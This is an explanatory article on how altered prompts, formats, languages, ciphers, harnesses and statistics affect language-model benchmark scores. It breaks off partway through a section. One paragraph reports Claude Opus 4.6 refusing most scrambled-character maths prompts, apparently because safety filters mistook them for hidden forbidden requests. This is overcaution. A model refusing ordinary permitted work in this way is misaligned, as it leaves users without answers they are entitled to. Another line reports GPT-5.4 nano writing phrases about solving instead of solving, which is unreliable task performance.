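Researchers can avoid accidental changes of meaning by using edits that a program can undo. The 13 transformations in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* are of this kind. They apply to 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students. Some insert "not not" before numbers or give words new names and define them in the prompt. Others mix the problem with a second one, reverse words or letters, or write the text into a grid. Here are three of them applied to the baker problem:

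| Transformation | Result |
|---|---|
| Double negation | A baker fills not not 4 trays with not not 6 rolls each and sells not not 9. How many are left? |
| Words in reverse order | left? are many How 9. sells and each rolls 6 with trays 4 fills baker A |
| Letters reversed within words | A rekab sllif 4 syart htiw 6 sllor hcae dna slles .9 woH ynam era ?tfel |

Two of the grids follow a "snake" pattern. Here is "A baker fills 4 trays" in both, with dots for spaces:

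```
Horizontal     Vertical

A.baker        Aerlsra
.sllif.        .k.l.ty
4.trays        bafi4.s
```

In the horizontal grid, the text runs left to right along the first row and right to left along the second. In the vertical grid, it runs down the first column and up the next. The horizontal grid leaves many words intact, while the vertical one breaks up nearly all of them. On the same 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% with the horizontal grid and 65% with the vertical one. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open model, scored 16% and about 1%.

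Averaged over all 13 transformations, GPT-5.4 and Gemini lost little, but Qwen3 lost 47% and Nvidia's Nemotron-7B lost 53%. The paper attributes such losses to reasoning that is overfitted to standard text, but they could also come from failures to decode the problems. The prompt included a plain-English explanation of the transformation and an instruction to recover the original problem before solving it. A model that solves 90% of ordinary problems but can decode only half of the scrambled ones would score about 45%, even though its mathematics is as good as before.

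The pattern of results fits this explanation. All the models coped fairly well with double negations and renamed words, which need little decoding. The open models had the most trouble with reversals and grids. Language models read text as tokens, and scrambling the letters of a word leaves a model with fragments it has rarely seen. A simple check would be to ask each model only for the decoded text and have a program compare it with the original. Researchers could then calculate accuracy on the problems that the model had decoded correctly. (Ciphers can also hide a problem that a model has memorized, but here the model is supposed to restore the familiar text before solving it.)

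Some failures may have been unfinished answers. The researchers limited replies to about 32,000 tokens and counted any reply that reached the limit as wrong. On problems written around the edge of a rectangle, Nemotron-7B scored zero and wrote 27,000 tokens on average, so many of its replies probably reached the limit.

Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, almost as much as Nemotron-7B, but for a different reason. It refused most of the prompts with scrambled characters, and the researchers suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged them as attempts to hide forbidden requests. Counting refusals as failures makes sense if the score measures how often a user gets a correct answer, but if it measures how well a model reasons, refusals should be reported separately. Dropping them would also be unfair, because a model that refuses the hardest transformations would then be scored only on the easier ones.

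In another test, which required no decoding, the researchers put several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the last. Every open model did worse on that problem than when it was given alone, while the closed models were less affected. The researchers attribute this to interference from the earlier problems, which received 10% to 16.5% of the open models' attention in the middle and late layers. These figures are averages over all the sampled answers, so we can't tell whether a model attended more to the earlier problems when it answered incorrectly.

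### Asking for the answer in JSON

Programs that use language models often need replies in a fixed format such as JSON. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured how requiring a format affects accuracy in six open models and four closed ones. It tested JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX on three reasoning benchmarks, covering mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles.

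Asking for a particular format in the prompt can lower a model's accuracy even without constrained decoding, in which a program blocks every token that would break the format. Lee and colleagues tested this by keeping the prompt the same and turning the blocking on and off. Across the open models, the request alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and the blocking lowered it by another 1.6. Of 72 combinations of model, benchmark and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect, and in 36 of these it was already present without blocking. Many researchers had attributed the lost accuracy to the blocking, since it can force a model away from what it would otherwise have written.

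Here too, average accuracy changed less than the individual answers did. Across the open models, it was 61.5% with free-form replies and 57.3% when the prompt asked for a specific format, but 24.1% of the answers that had been right became wrong. These figures imply that about 15 in every 100 answers went from right to wrong and 10 or 11 went from wrong to right. Some of the changes in both directions may be due to ordinary variation between runs.

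Lee and colleagues think that asking for a format makes models write out less of their reasoning. Formatted replies were shorter than free-form ones 71% of the time, and right answers turned wrong most often when the length had changed the most. If so, the models could still solve the problems but were skipping some of the work. To test this, the researchers let the open models answer freely, then asked them to reformat the answer. Compared with asking for both at once, this significantly raised accuracy in 42 of the 72 combinations and lowered it in two. Turning on the models' hidden reasoning also helped in 43 combinations but hurt in 11.

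Three of the closed models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) lost no points on average when the prompt asked for a format. GPT-5.4 nano gained 13.5 points on logic puzzles in JSON, apparently because the template led it to work through the clues more reliably. But its mathematics score fell by 59.4 points when the researchers enforced XML. It had begun filling the answer field with phrases about solving the problem instead of solving it.

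### Where Haiku's 36 points went

*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) reports a large loss for Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the models that lost nothing in Lee and colleagues' tests. The test used 100 of the hardest problems in MATH. The ordinary prompt was 82 characters long and asked the model to think step by step and give a number. The JSON prompt was 1,774 characters long and asked for many fields: what the problem means, the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the final answer.

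Comparing these two prompts would mix the effect of JSON with the effect of much more detailed instructions. Fan therefore wrote a third prompt that asked for the same content in ordinary prose. The gap between the short prompt and the detailed prose shows what the extra instructions cost, and the gap between the prose and the JSON shows what the format adds. These are average scores over three runs, in percent:

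| Model | Step by step | Detailed prose | JSON | Loss from detail | Further loss in JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 | 8.0 | 28.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 | 8.6 | 19.4 |

Haiku lost 36.2 points in all, and the decomposition assigns 28.2 of them to JSON. But replies could be no longer than 2,048 tokens, and 49% of Haiku's JSON replies hit that limit. Nearly all of those were marked wrong. Fan then raised the limit:

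| Prompt and token limit | Haiku's score | Replies cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step, 2,048 | 88.7 | 0% |
| JSON, 2,048 | 52.5 | 49% |
| JSON, 4,096 | 81.7 | 9% |
| JSON, 8,192 | 84.0 | 2% |

With the highest limit, the total loss shrank from 36.2 points to 4.7. Haiku's JSON score was then higher than its score with detailed prose under the old limit, so a fair comparison would need the higher limit for both. Fan treats running out of tokens as one way a format uses up a model's capacity, which is reasonable for a developer who has to keep replies short. But most of the 28.2 points reflect the experimenter stopping the model before it had finished, not how well it reasoned.

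GPT-4o mini never hit the limit, and raising it increased the score only from 34% to 36%, so its loss needs another explanation. Fan also tried simpler templates, and one with a single field for reasoning lowered GPT-4o mini's score only from 59.0% to 58.3%. The main problem was therefore probably the long list of required fields, not JSON's brackets and quotation marks. The model scored 56.7% when it could reason freely before filling in the long template, but 37.4% when it had to do both at once.

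Haiku also did well with the simple template, scoring 90.3%. This fits Lee and colleagues' results, since their templates had little more than a field for reasoning and one for the answer. The two papers' results for Haiku are therefore more consistent than they first appear. However, removing the reasoning field can sharply lower scores. GPT-4o scored 56.3% with the ordinary prompt and 17.0% with a template that had room only for the answer.

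In the experiment with different templates, Sonnet 4.6 first scored 93% with the long one, but two later runs gave 60% and 63%. Its scores with the other prompts that Fan repeated stayed about the same. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how the company was serving the model, not to the format. But a change that lowers scores with only one format still makes the system sensitive to that format. Without knowing what changed, we can't say that strong models in general are unaffected by long templates.

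Fan also tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 133 AIME problems, where it scored 96.2% in free form and 91.0% in JSON. It solved ten problems only in free form and three only in JSON. If format made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 9% of the time. With hidden reasoning turned on, its JSON score rose to 94.7%.

### How a style can trigger a short answer

Training data can teach a model to associate a style of question with a style of answer. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, studied this in Tülu 3, an open model with public training data. Developers turn a model that only continues text into an assistant by training it further on many datasets, each meant to teach one kind of behavior. The model may also learn unintended habits, such as linking the layout of one dataset's questions to the length of their answers.

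Some of Tülu 3's training data is for extracting facts from a text. The prompts in this data use phrases such as "You will be shown" and the heading "Context:", and they usually ask for a reply like "YES" or "No". Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 logical reasoning questions in this style without asking for short answers. Tülu 3's replies became 70% shorter on average, often a single word, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which had different training data, hardly changed on the same questions.

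The comparison with Qwen2-7B makes it unlikely that the new style simply made the questions harder. It also suggests that Tülu 3 could still solve them but had stopped writing out its reasoning. Adding "Show your working" to the restyled questions would test this. If the score recovered, the style must have affected how the model answered rather than whether it could reason.

Murray and colleagues found a similar problem with LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics. In one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets, 23% of the prompts contained LaTeX, compared with 0.07% in the others, and 65% of the answers used SymPy, a Python algebra library. Tülu 3 cannot run Python, so it has to make up the output of any SymPy code it writes. Adding LaTeX commands to ordinary mathematics problems made it use SymPy 50% more often, and its accuracy fell.

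The evidence for these two cases is correlation between the training data and the model's behavior. For a third behavior, the researchers showed cause and effect by retraining the model. About 250 training examples had questions such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", with replies explaining that he did not. After training on them, Tülu 3 wrongly answered that Benjamin Franklin did not invent the lightning rod. When the model was retrained with fewer of these examples, or with added examples about real inventions, it made such errors less often.

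Newer models have similar habits, though outsiders can't trace them to the data. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and the correct answer was 5+8=13. A grader looking for "yes" would mark this as an arithmetic error, even though the model gave the correct sum.

### The test setup as a format

Some benchmarks need many exchanges with a model, and the software that runs them, called a harness, controls what the model sees at each step. In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize, a model plays unfamiliar games and has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all the games.

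In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that scores tripled with two changes: keeping that reasoning, and summarizing older parts of the conversation when it grew too long. ARC Prize replied that its official scores use one standard approach for every company's models so that the comparison is fair.

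ARC Prize has since begun to report two scores. Its Standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to write for itself. Its Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, at each setting for how much the model reasons:

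| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both columns use the same games and winning moves. Reasoning effort seems to make a very large difference to scores with the Standard harness, where low effort does worse than none. It makes almost no difference with the Provider Adapter, partly because those scores are already close to 100%.

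Each set of scores is useful for a different question. ARC Prize says that the Standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, and that a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its maker designed for it. Its scores are better evidence of whether GPT-6 Astra can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game. Human players remember their reasoning from one move to the next, and a model that loses its reasoning after every move has to solve a memory problem as well as the game. The Standard scores are better evidence of how well the model plays when it has only its own notes.

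Mixing the two kinds of score can badly exaggerate progress. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78%, GPT-6 at 99.95% and its November successor, GPT-6.2, at 100% in the same column, without showing which harness produced each score. When GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 were both run with ARC Prize's own setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

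## Changing the language, script or vocabulary

Translating the baker problem into German and putting it into a cipher both change the text, but researchers use them to answer different questions. Translation tests whether an ability carries over to another language. A model that solves the problem in English and fails it in German may still reason well in English. A cipher replaces letters or words consistently, which hides the familiar text but keeps the problem's structure, so it tests whether a score depended on recognizing familiar material.

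A cipher suits only problems whose prompts explain what the hidden words meant for the solution, such as language puzzles, planning problems and games with written rules. A German reader knows what "verkauft" means, but if a baker with 24 rolls "dorps" 9 of them, the reader can't tell whether 15 or 33 remain.

### Mathematics in other languages

*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Smart and colleagues, 2026) presents 100 school arithmetic problems as templates in 15 languages. Native speakers translated the templates, usually with help from a language model, and replaced foreign currencies and units with local ones. A program then filled each template with 20 sets of names and numbers, so a memorized answer would rarely help.

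The researchers tested open models of many sizes and estimated how much each factor mattered. They measured a language's resources by its number of pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Each standard deviation increase in resources, on a logarithmic scale, roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer. Each standard deviation of grammatical difference from English lowered the odds by about a fifth. Model size mattered more than either factor. A model with 32 billion parameters did about as well in Marathi as one with 10 billion did in English. Larger models, and models that reasoned before answering, had smaller gaps between high- and low-resource languages, but neither size nor reasoning did much to offset the effect of a very different grammar.

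These factors explained 92% of the variation between languages but only 23% of the variation in how particular models did in particular languages. They can therefore predict that Marathi will be hard, but not that one developer's model will be unusually bad at it.

Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues (2026), in *PluraMath*, tested 27 models on harder problems in 18 languages with fewer resources, including Lower Sorbian, which has about 7,000 native speakers. Scores averaged 2.15 points lower than in high-resource languages. The gap was 0.67 points for Greek and Polish but 4.86 for Chuvash and Amharic. These figures are hard to interpret because replies were limited to about 2,000 tokens, and people who read a sample found that models often reached this limit in every language. High scores were also associated mainly with following instructions well, including putting the answer in the required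 box.

Scores on a published translation may also understate the gap, since models can memorize translated problems too. *MGSM-Pro* (2026) changed the numbers in MGSM, a set of 250 GSM8K problems professionally translated into ten other languages. Scores in many low-resource languages fell sharply. Gemini 3.0 Pro's scores fell less than those of Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-4.1.

### Wrong translations and misread answers

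A gap between languages may come from the test rather than the model. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) noticed that GPT-5 scored 97.6% on MGSM in English and 95.2% in Swahili but 80.0% in French, although far more training text is available in French than in Swahili.

Much of the French gap came from a widely used grading program that assumed English number formats. It deleted commas and treated every full stop as a decimal point, so it would have read "2.000", meaning two thousand, as 2. Reading French numbers correctly raised GPT-5's score by 10 points. In Bengali, Gemma 3 27B scored 45.2%, mainly because it often wrote its answers in Bengali numerals. Its score rose to 91.2% after the researchers converted the numerals and corrected the questions.

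Some of the translations were also wrong. In one English problem, every second glass costs 60% of the full price, but in the German version, each additional glass does. Another question is how many girls are not in the girl scouts, and the German version is missing the "not". A model that reasons correctly from the German is marked wrong on these questions. Correcting the questions raised GPT-5's French score by another 8.4 points, to 1.2 points (three questions) below its English score.

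The corrected benchmark may make the gap look too small. Peter and colleagues looked for bad translations among the questions that most of the strong models had failed, and kept revising these until models could solve them. They could also have revised questions that were correct but hard to understand in Telugu. This possible bias does not affect the 10 points from number formats. Some weaker models still had a large gap after the corrections. For example, GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, scored 99.6% in English and 81.2% in Swahili.

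### Misreading the question or reasoning in a weaker language

With a sound translation and fair grading, a model can still fail because it misunderstands the question or because it reasons less well in that language. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, separated these causes with two interventions. The models they tested usually reasoned in English, whatever the language of the question. In one condition, the researchers started the model's reasoning with the benchmark's own English version of the problem. In another, they took the answer from the reasoning instead of the final reply, in case the model had made a mistake when it switched back to Swahili. These are the scores of Qwen3-4B on the easiest problems in PolyMath, a multilingual mathematics benchmark:

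| Condition | English | Telugu | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 96.5 | 69.9 | 29.3 |
| Answer taken from the reasoning | 96.0 | 70.9 | 31.7 |
| English version supplied | 95.2 | 87.7 | 88.0 |
| Both | 95.2 | 89.3 | 90.1 |

The gap between English and Swahili was 67.2 points. Supplying the English version added 58.7 points by itself and 58.4 when the answer was already being taken from the reasoning. Kang and colleagues average these two gains and attribute about 59 points to misunderstanding and, by the same calculation, about 2 to the final reply. They attribute the remaining 6 to reasoning, though those points could have any cause that the two interventions did not remove.

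Translation errors or memorization, rather than the model's difficulty with Swahili, may account for some of the 59 points. Switching to English would have removed any errors in the Swahili translations, and it might have helped a model that had memorized the original problems. Researchers could check for translation errors by having Swahili speakers correct the problems, and for memorization by changing the numbers.

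Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Input Understanding*, controlled the language of the reasoning as well. To make a model reason in Swahili, they began its reasoning with a Swahili sentence meaning "I will start thinking in Swahili". Qwen3-4B had these scores on PolyMath's medium problems:

| Language of the question | Language of the reasoning | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 53.6% |
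| English | French, Russian, Chinese, Japanese or Korean | 44.5% |
| Swahili or Telugu | English | 29.2% |
| English | Swahili or Telugu | 2.0% |

In the bottom row, the question was in English, so the model should have understood it as well as before. Zhang and colleagues compared the written reasoning with correct English solutions and found that the model often skipped intermediate results or used them in the wrong order. In one case, it calculated tax on the price before a discount, then repeated itself until it reached its length limit. Restarting the model when it began to repeat itself raised scores in these languages. Part of the drop to 2% therefore came from trouble producing a long text in Swahili or Telugu, rather than from an inability to do the mathematics.

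The two studies are compatible. A model that can choose its language reads the Swahili and reasons in English, so its main difficulty is understanding the question. If it has to reason in Swahili, perhaps because a student needs to follow the steps, that is a second difficulty and may be a larger one. The scores are not comparable across the studies, since Qwen3-4B got 74.7% on the medium problems in English in Kang and colleagues' tests and 53.6% in Zhang and colleagues'.

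### When a literal translation changes the task

Unlike the answer to an arithmetic problem, implied meaning often depends on a language's idioms and customs. "The kitchen is a bit warm", for instance, can be a request to open a window. In *PILAPS*, Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026) tested such inferences with 1,886 multiple-choice questions, half in English and half in Mandarin Chinese. They adapted names, places and idioms for Chinese readers instead of translating them literally, and left out five jokes whose puns would not work in Chinese. For longer dialogues, they took scenes from a different television comedy in each language.

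On average, the eight models scored 66.8% in English and 63.5% in Chinese. The four models from Chinese developers scored higher in Chinese (70.7%) than in English (67.4%), while the other four scored lower in Chinese (56.3%) than in English (66.1%).

The gap between languages also depended on the task. On one set of short written scenarios, average accuracy was 83.3% in English and 74.2% in Chinese for recognizing deceit, but 65.7% in both languages for irony. This set had only 165 questions per language, spread over seven tasks, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

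Cao and colleagues also compared three kinds of prompt: a plain question, a request to reason step by step, and a request to consider what the speaker was thinking. The table shows each model's Chinese score minus its English score, in points.

| Model | Plain | Step by step | Speaker's thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +5.0 | +0.7 | +1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | +3.3 | +1.2 | +9.0 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | −0.6 | −1.1 | −0.4 |
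| Llama-3.3-70B | −12.4 | −9.9 | −9.7 |

A researcher who tested Qwen3-8B with just one of these prompts could have reported a Chinese advantage of 1 point or 9, depending on which one they chose. The effect of using Chinese also varies between models. A model's origin may not explain this variation, since Gemini did almost equally well in both languages and each developer's models differ in many other ways.

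Researchers can change a question's script without changing its language. *RegioZH* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models understand expressions from five Chinese-speaking regions. Converting the Hong Kong questions from Traditional to Simplified characters substantially lowered scores, while the same conversion slightly raised scores on the Taiwanese questions. The Hong Kong questions contain many Cantonese words and constructions, which models have probably seen mostly in Traditional characters. The script may also indicate where a speaker comes from, which is useful evidence in a test of regional meanings. The drop on the Hong Kong questions is therefore weak evidence that models were using a shortcut.

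### A cipher that keeps the grammar

*LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies ciphers to 82 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, the contest that Majmudar and Filatova also used. The ciphers change the spelling so that a model cannot rely on already knowing the language. The model has to solve the puzzle in its new spelling, whereas with the scrambled mathematics problems it had to recover the original text.

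A random swap of letters could destroy the pattern that a solver has to find. One of the puzzles concerns the Turkish suffix meaning "without", which has four forms:

| Form of the suffix | Used when the word's last vowel is |
|---|---|
| -sız | a or ı (an *i* without a dot) |
| -siz | e or i |
| -suz | o or u |
| -süz | ö or ü |

The two vowels in each row form a pair because speakers make them with the same lip shape and tongue position. A cipher can swap one pair for another but must not split a pair.

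Suppose that e and i become a and ı, a and ı become o and u, and o and u become e and i. Among the consonants, let *s* become *k*, *z* become *n*, *v* become *l*, *p* become *t* and *r* become *m*. Three Turkish words then change as follows:

| Meaning | Turkish | With "without" | In cipher | With "without" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | ev | evsiz | al | alkın |
| Water | su | susuz | ki | kikin |
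| Money | para | parasız | tomo | tomokun |

Someone who knows Turkish would not recognize *tomokun*, but the rule can still be worked out. The suffix is *-kın* after *a*, *-kin* after *i* and *-kun* after *o*, matching Turkish *-sız*, *-siz* and *-suz* with *k* in place of *s* and *n* in place of *z*.

Khouja and colleagues wrote separate rules for enciphering each puzzle. They treated letter combinations that stand for one sound, like the English *sh*, as single units. They left personal names unchanged, along with borrowed words that could help a solver, and removed the language's name and other background information. A program then generated up to six ciphers for each puzzle and applied them to the questions and answers. Including the originals, this produced 6,995 question parts.

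The best models scored about 59% with the original spelling, but the highest score in cipher was 48%, by GPT-5. Recall of published answers does not explain the whole drop, because models lost a similar amount on five puzzles they tried before the puzzles were published. Knowledge of the languages probably explains more of it. When the researchers removed the information needed to solve the puzzles, GPT-4o still got 8% right in the original spelling and 2% in cipher. In one case, it simply translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh. Among the harder puzzles, scores also fell more for languages with more speakers.

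A cipher might lower scores just by making words harder to read. Two medalists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample and confirmed that the same steps still led to the solutions. The researchers also randomly gave 172 people either the original or an enciphered version of one of six easier puzzles. The cipher lowered their scores by 5.7%. On the same six puzzles, it lowered the models' scores by 8.6% on average, and the reasoning models' scores by 5.8%. The unfamiliar spelling alone could therefore account for the reasoning models' losses on these puzzles. The drop on the whole benchmark is larger, at about 11 points, but nobody measured the cipher's effect on people's scores on the harder puzzles.

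Unfamiliar spelling can also affect how a model's software divides words into tokens. To test this, Khouja and colleagues gave the open model Aya-23-35B puzzles with a dash between all the letters, or with each letter as a separate token. Neither change improved its scores. Dashes lowered its score on the original puzzles from 8.7% to 5.1%, close to the 5.0% it had scored on the puzzles in cipher without dashes. This could mean that familiar spelling had been helping the model, or that it has trouble reading single letters. Results from one model with such low scores can't show which explanation is right.

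Khouja and colleagues also report each model's worst result across the ciphers of a puzzle, and GPT-5 scores 29% on this measure. This exaggerates the model's fragility, because the lowest of six scores will be below their average even if the scores vary only by chance.

### Renaming actions and objects

In 2022, Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues used a similar disguise in Blocksworld, a planning task in which a solver rearranges stacks of blocks, following written rules about which moves are possible. They gave the actions unrelated names, such as "attack" for picking up a block and "succumb" for putting one down. The names don't affect a conventional planning program, which does equally well on both versions. GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary problems and almost none of the renamed ones.

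In 2024, the same group reported that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of those with the odd words and 37.3% of those with random strings for names. The version with odd words had been public for two years, so it may have been in the model's training data.

Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, compare different kinds of new names more thoroughly. They gave four models the complete rules of 35 games in a logical notation and asked for the state of the game after five given moves. A program checked the answers. The researchers then replaced the names in the rules with numbered placeholders ("term1", "term2"), unrelated dictionary words such as "chair" and "forest", or random strings of five to eight characters. The table shows the percentage of final states each model got exactly right.

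| Model | Original names | Random strings | Placeholders | Dictionary words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4 | 64.3 | 58.3 | 52.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1 | 41.1 | 42.7 | 31.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 38.9 | 7.9 | 8.3 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.3 | 5.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Świechowski and colleagues call the losses mild. That is fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro but not for GPT-OSS-120B, which lost about four fifths of its correct answers even with random strings. Gemini's results are good evidence that it could often follow the rules without help from the names.

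Every model's score fell most with dictionary words. Świechowski and colleagues think that the words' ordinary meanings conflicted with the rules of the games, and that placeholders were hard to tell apart because they looked so similar. Random strings have neither problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 21 points with dictionary words but only 9 with random strings, so the choice of replacement names alone made a difference of 12 points. A researcher who had tested only dictionary words might have attributed the whole loss to the missing original names.

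Original names can mislead a model too. In a game called *farmers*, the written rules omit two rules that common sense would suggest, so a player who buys or grows an item loses any goods of a different kind. The Gemini models played as if players kept those goods, and so got the state of the game wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro could still read the rules correctly, since it pointed out the missing ones when the researchers asked whether the rules contained mistakes.

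### What a disguise costs

Even a disguise with neutral names can increase the number of tokens in a problem, because rare strings usually break into more tokens than common words do. The same happens with scripts that are less common in training data. Hämmerl and colleagues split problems into tokens as a Qwen3 model does and found that problems in Hindi, Odia and Amharic were much longer than the same problems in English. A model that reasons in one of these languages will reach a fixed limit on reply tokens sooner.

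A model may also need more time to reach the same answer. In *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, Li renamed the terms in a set of exercises about whole numbers written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Every model took longer with the new names. A strict limit on time or tokens could turn this delay into lower measured accuracy, as happened with Claude Haiku's long JSON replies, so researchers should report reply length and the share of replies cut off along with the scores.

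It is easier to estimate how much renaming alone lowers scores on material that no model can already know. *SynthWorlds* provides two collections of documents about worlds with identical structure, one in which real-world knowledge helps and another in which it is meaningless. The difference in scores between the two includes both the loss of that knowledge and any difficulty with the new names. To separate these effects, researchers could rename everything in the invented world a second time, using the same kind of names as in their main experiment. A model would have no knowledge to lose, so any further drop would come from the new names.

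## Telling a real change in score from noise and scoring errors

If a model scores 63% on a benchmark's original problems and 58% on their variants, it may have been relying on recall or a shortcut. Chance, or a grading program that misread some answers, could also explain the five-point difference. GSM-Symbolic, the best-known experiment with altered arithmetic problems, is a useful example of how hard it can be to tell which explanation is right, because a second team has rerun most of it.

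### GSM-Symbolic and its rerun

In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates whose names and numbers a program could replace. A template for the baker problem might produce "Maria fills 7 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 12". They generated 50 versions of each problem and tested 25 models. Scores were generally lower on the new versions than on the originals, and the researchers concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

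Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the comparison with 20 of these models, all open and with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They left out OpenAI's four models because of the cost, and a Microsoft model that they could not get to run. Of the 20 models, 19 again scored lower on the new versions, and the average score fell by 5.3 points. But only eight of the changes were statistically significant, meaning that chance would produce a change that large less than 5% of the time if the new names and numbers made no difference.

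### Why 5,000 variants are not 5,000 separate tests

All versions of the baker problem need the same steps, so a model that leaves out the step of subtracting the rolls sold will probably fail most of them. Gemma 2 27B, the largest model in the rerun, got either all 51 versions right or all 51 wrong on 56 of the 100 problems. After a few versions of such a problem, the rest add almost no information. A statistical test that treats the 5,000 answers as independent will therefore greatly understate the uncertainty in the average.

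The originals limit precision even more, because each model answered each of them only once. With 100 independent answers and a true success rate of 60%, a score has a standard error of 4.9 points, so a drop of seven points could easily be chance. Comparing each original with its own variants helps, because hard templates are hard in both sets and much of the variation in difficulty cancels out.

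Długosz and colleagues did this with a mixed model, a statistical method for data that come in groups. For each language model, they fitted the equation

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × *V* + *u*

where *p* is the chance of a correct answer, and *V* is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant. Each template has its own value of *u*, which is high for easy problems and low for hard ones. The number *a* sets the general level, and *b* is the effect of changing the names and numbers. The method is "mixed" because it estimates *b* as a single fixed number but treats the values of *u* as random draws from a bell-shaped distribution.

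The fraction *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds of a correct answer, and changing an original problem into a variant multiplies those odds by *e*^*b*, the odds ratio. For Gemma 2 9B, the odds ratio was 0.43. If the model had an 80% chance of solving an original, its odds would be 4 to 1 on the original and 1.72 to 1 on the variant, which is a 63% chance. If it had a 99% chance, the same odds ratio would lower that chance by only about one percentage point. Across all the problems, the model's score fell from 69.0% to 61.1%.

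To measure the uncertainty, the researchers drew 100 templates at random, allowing repeats, and refitted the equation to all the versions of those templates. They did this 2,000 times for each model. Drawing whole templates rather than single answers preserves the connection between versions of the same template. For Gemma 2 9B, 95% of the odds ratios were between 0.17 and 0.92. This range excludes 1, which would mean no effect, but includes both very large and very small effects. When the researchers instead calculated the uncertainty from a single fit, they found significant effects for ten models rather than eight, so the count depends partly on the method.

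Generating 500 versions of each problem instead of 50 would not have helped much. Writing more templates, or sampling several answers to each original problem, would have been a better use of the same effort.

### Larger numbers in the variants

Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that the range of numbers had not grown significantly. Długosz and colleagues extracted every whole number written in digits and found that those in the variants tended to be larger. The largest gap between the two distributions is 12 percentage points. When they tested this gap for significance, they treated every number as independent, even though 50 versions of one template contain similar numbers. This is the mistake they warn against. But they compared all the numbers in both sets, so the shift exists regardless of the test's result.

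Larger numbers could lower a score through slips in arithmetic, even if the model sets up every calculation correctly. Długosz and colleagues measured a problem's numerical load by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its numbers. For the baker's 4, 6 and 9, the load is 0.60 + 0.78 + 0.95 = 2.33, and for 14, 16 and 29 it is 3.81. They then added this load to the equation, so that *b* would show only the effect that number size did not explain. These are the odds ratios for the eight models, where 1 means no effect:

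| Model | Before | After allowing for number size | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.23 | 0.31 | Yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.33 | 0.59 | No |
| Gemma 2B | 0.42 | 0.49 | No |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.43 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Mathstral 7B | 0.47 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.49 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 0.50 | 0.58 | No |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.50 | 0.66 | No |

The paper says that number size accounts for significance in half of the cases. That is true of the last column, but it overstates how much number size explains. The effect shrank a great deal for Phi-3.5-mini but hardly changed for Gemma 2B. Gemma 2B's p-value rose from 0.030 to 0.081, which put it above the 5% threshold for significance but is not evidence that the effect has gone away.

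### The same models with other prompts

The original prompt contained eight worked examples and the phrase "Let's think step by step". Długosz and colleagues wrote four alternatives. Two used reworded examples, one of which had headings for the given facts, the quantity to find and the solution. The other two asked for a Python function, which a computer then ran, so the model did not have to do the arithmetic. The table shows the change in points from originals to variants.

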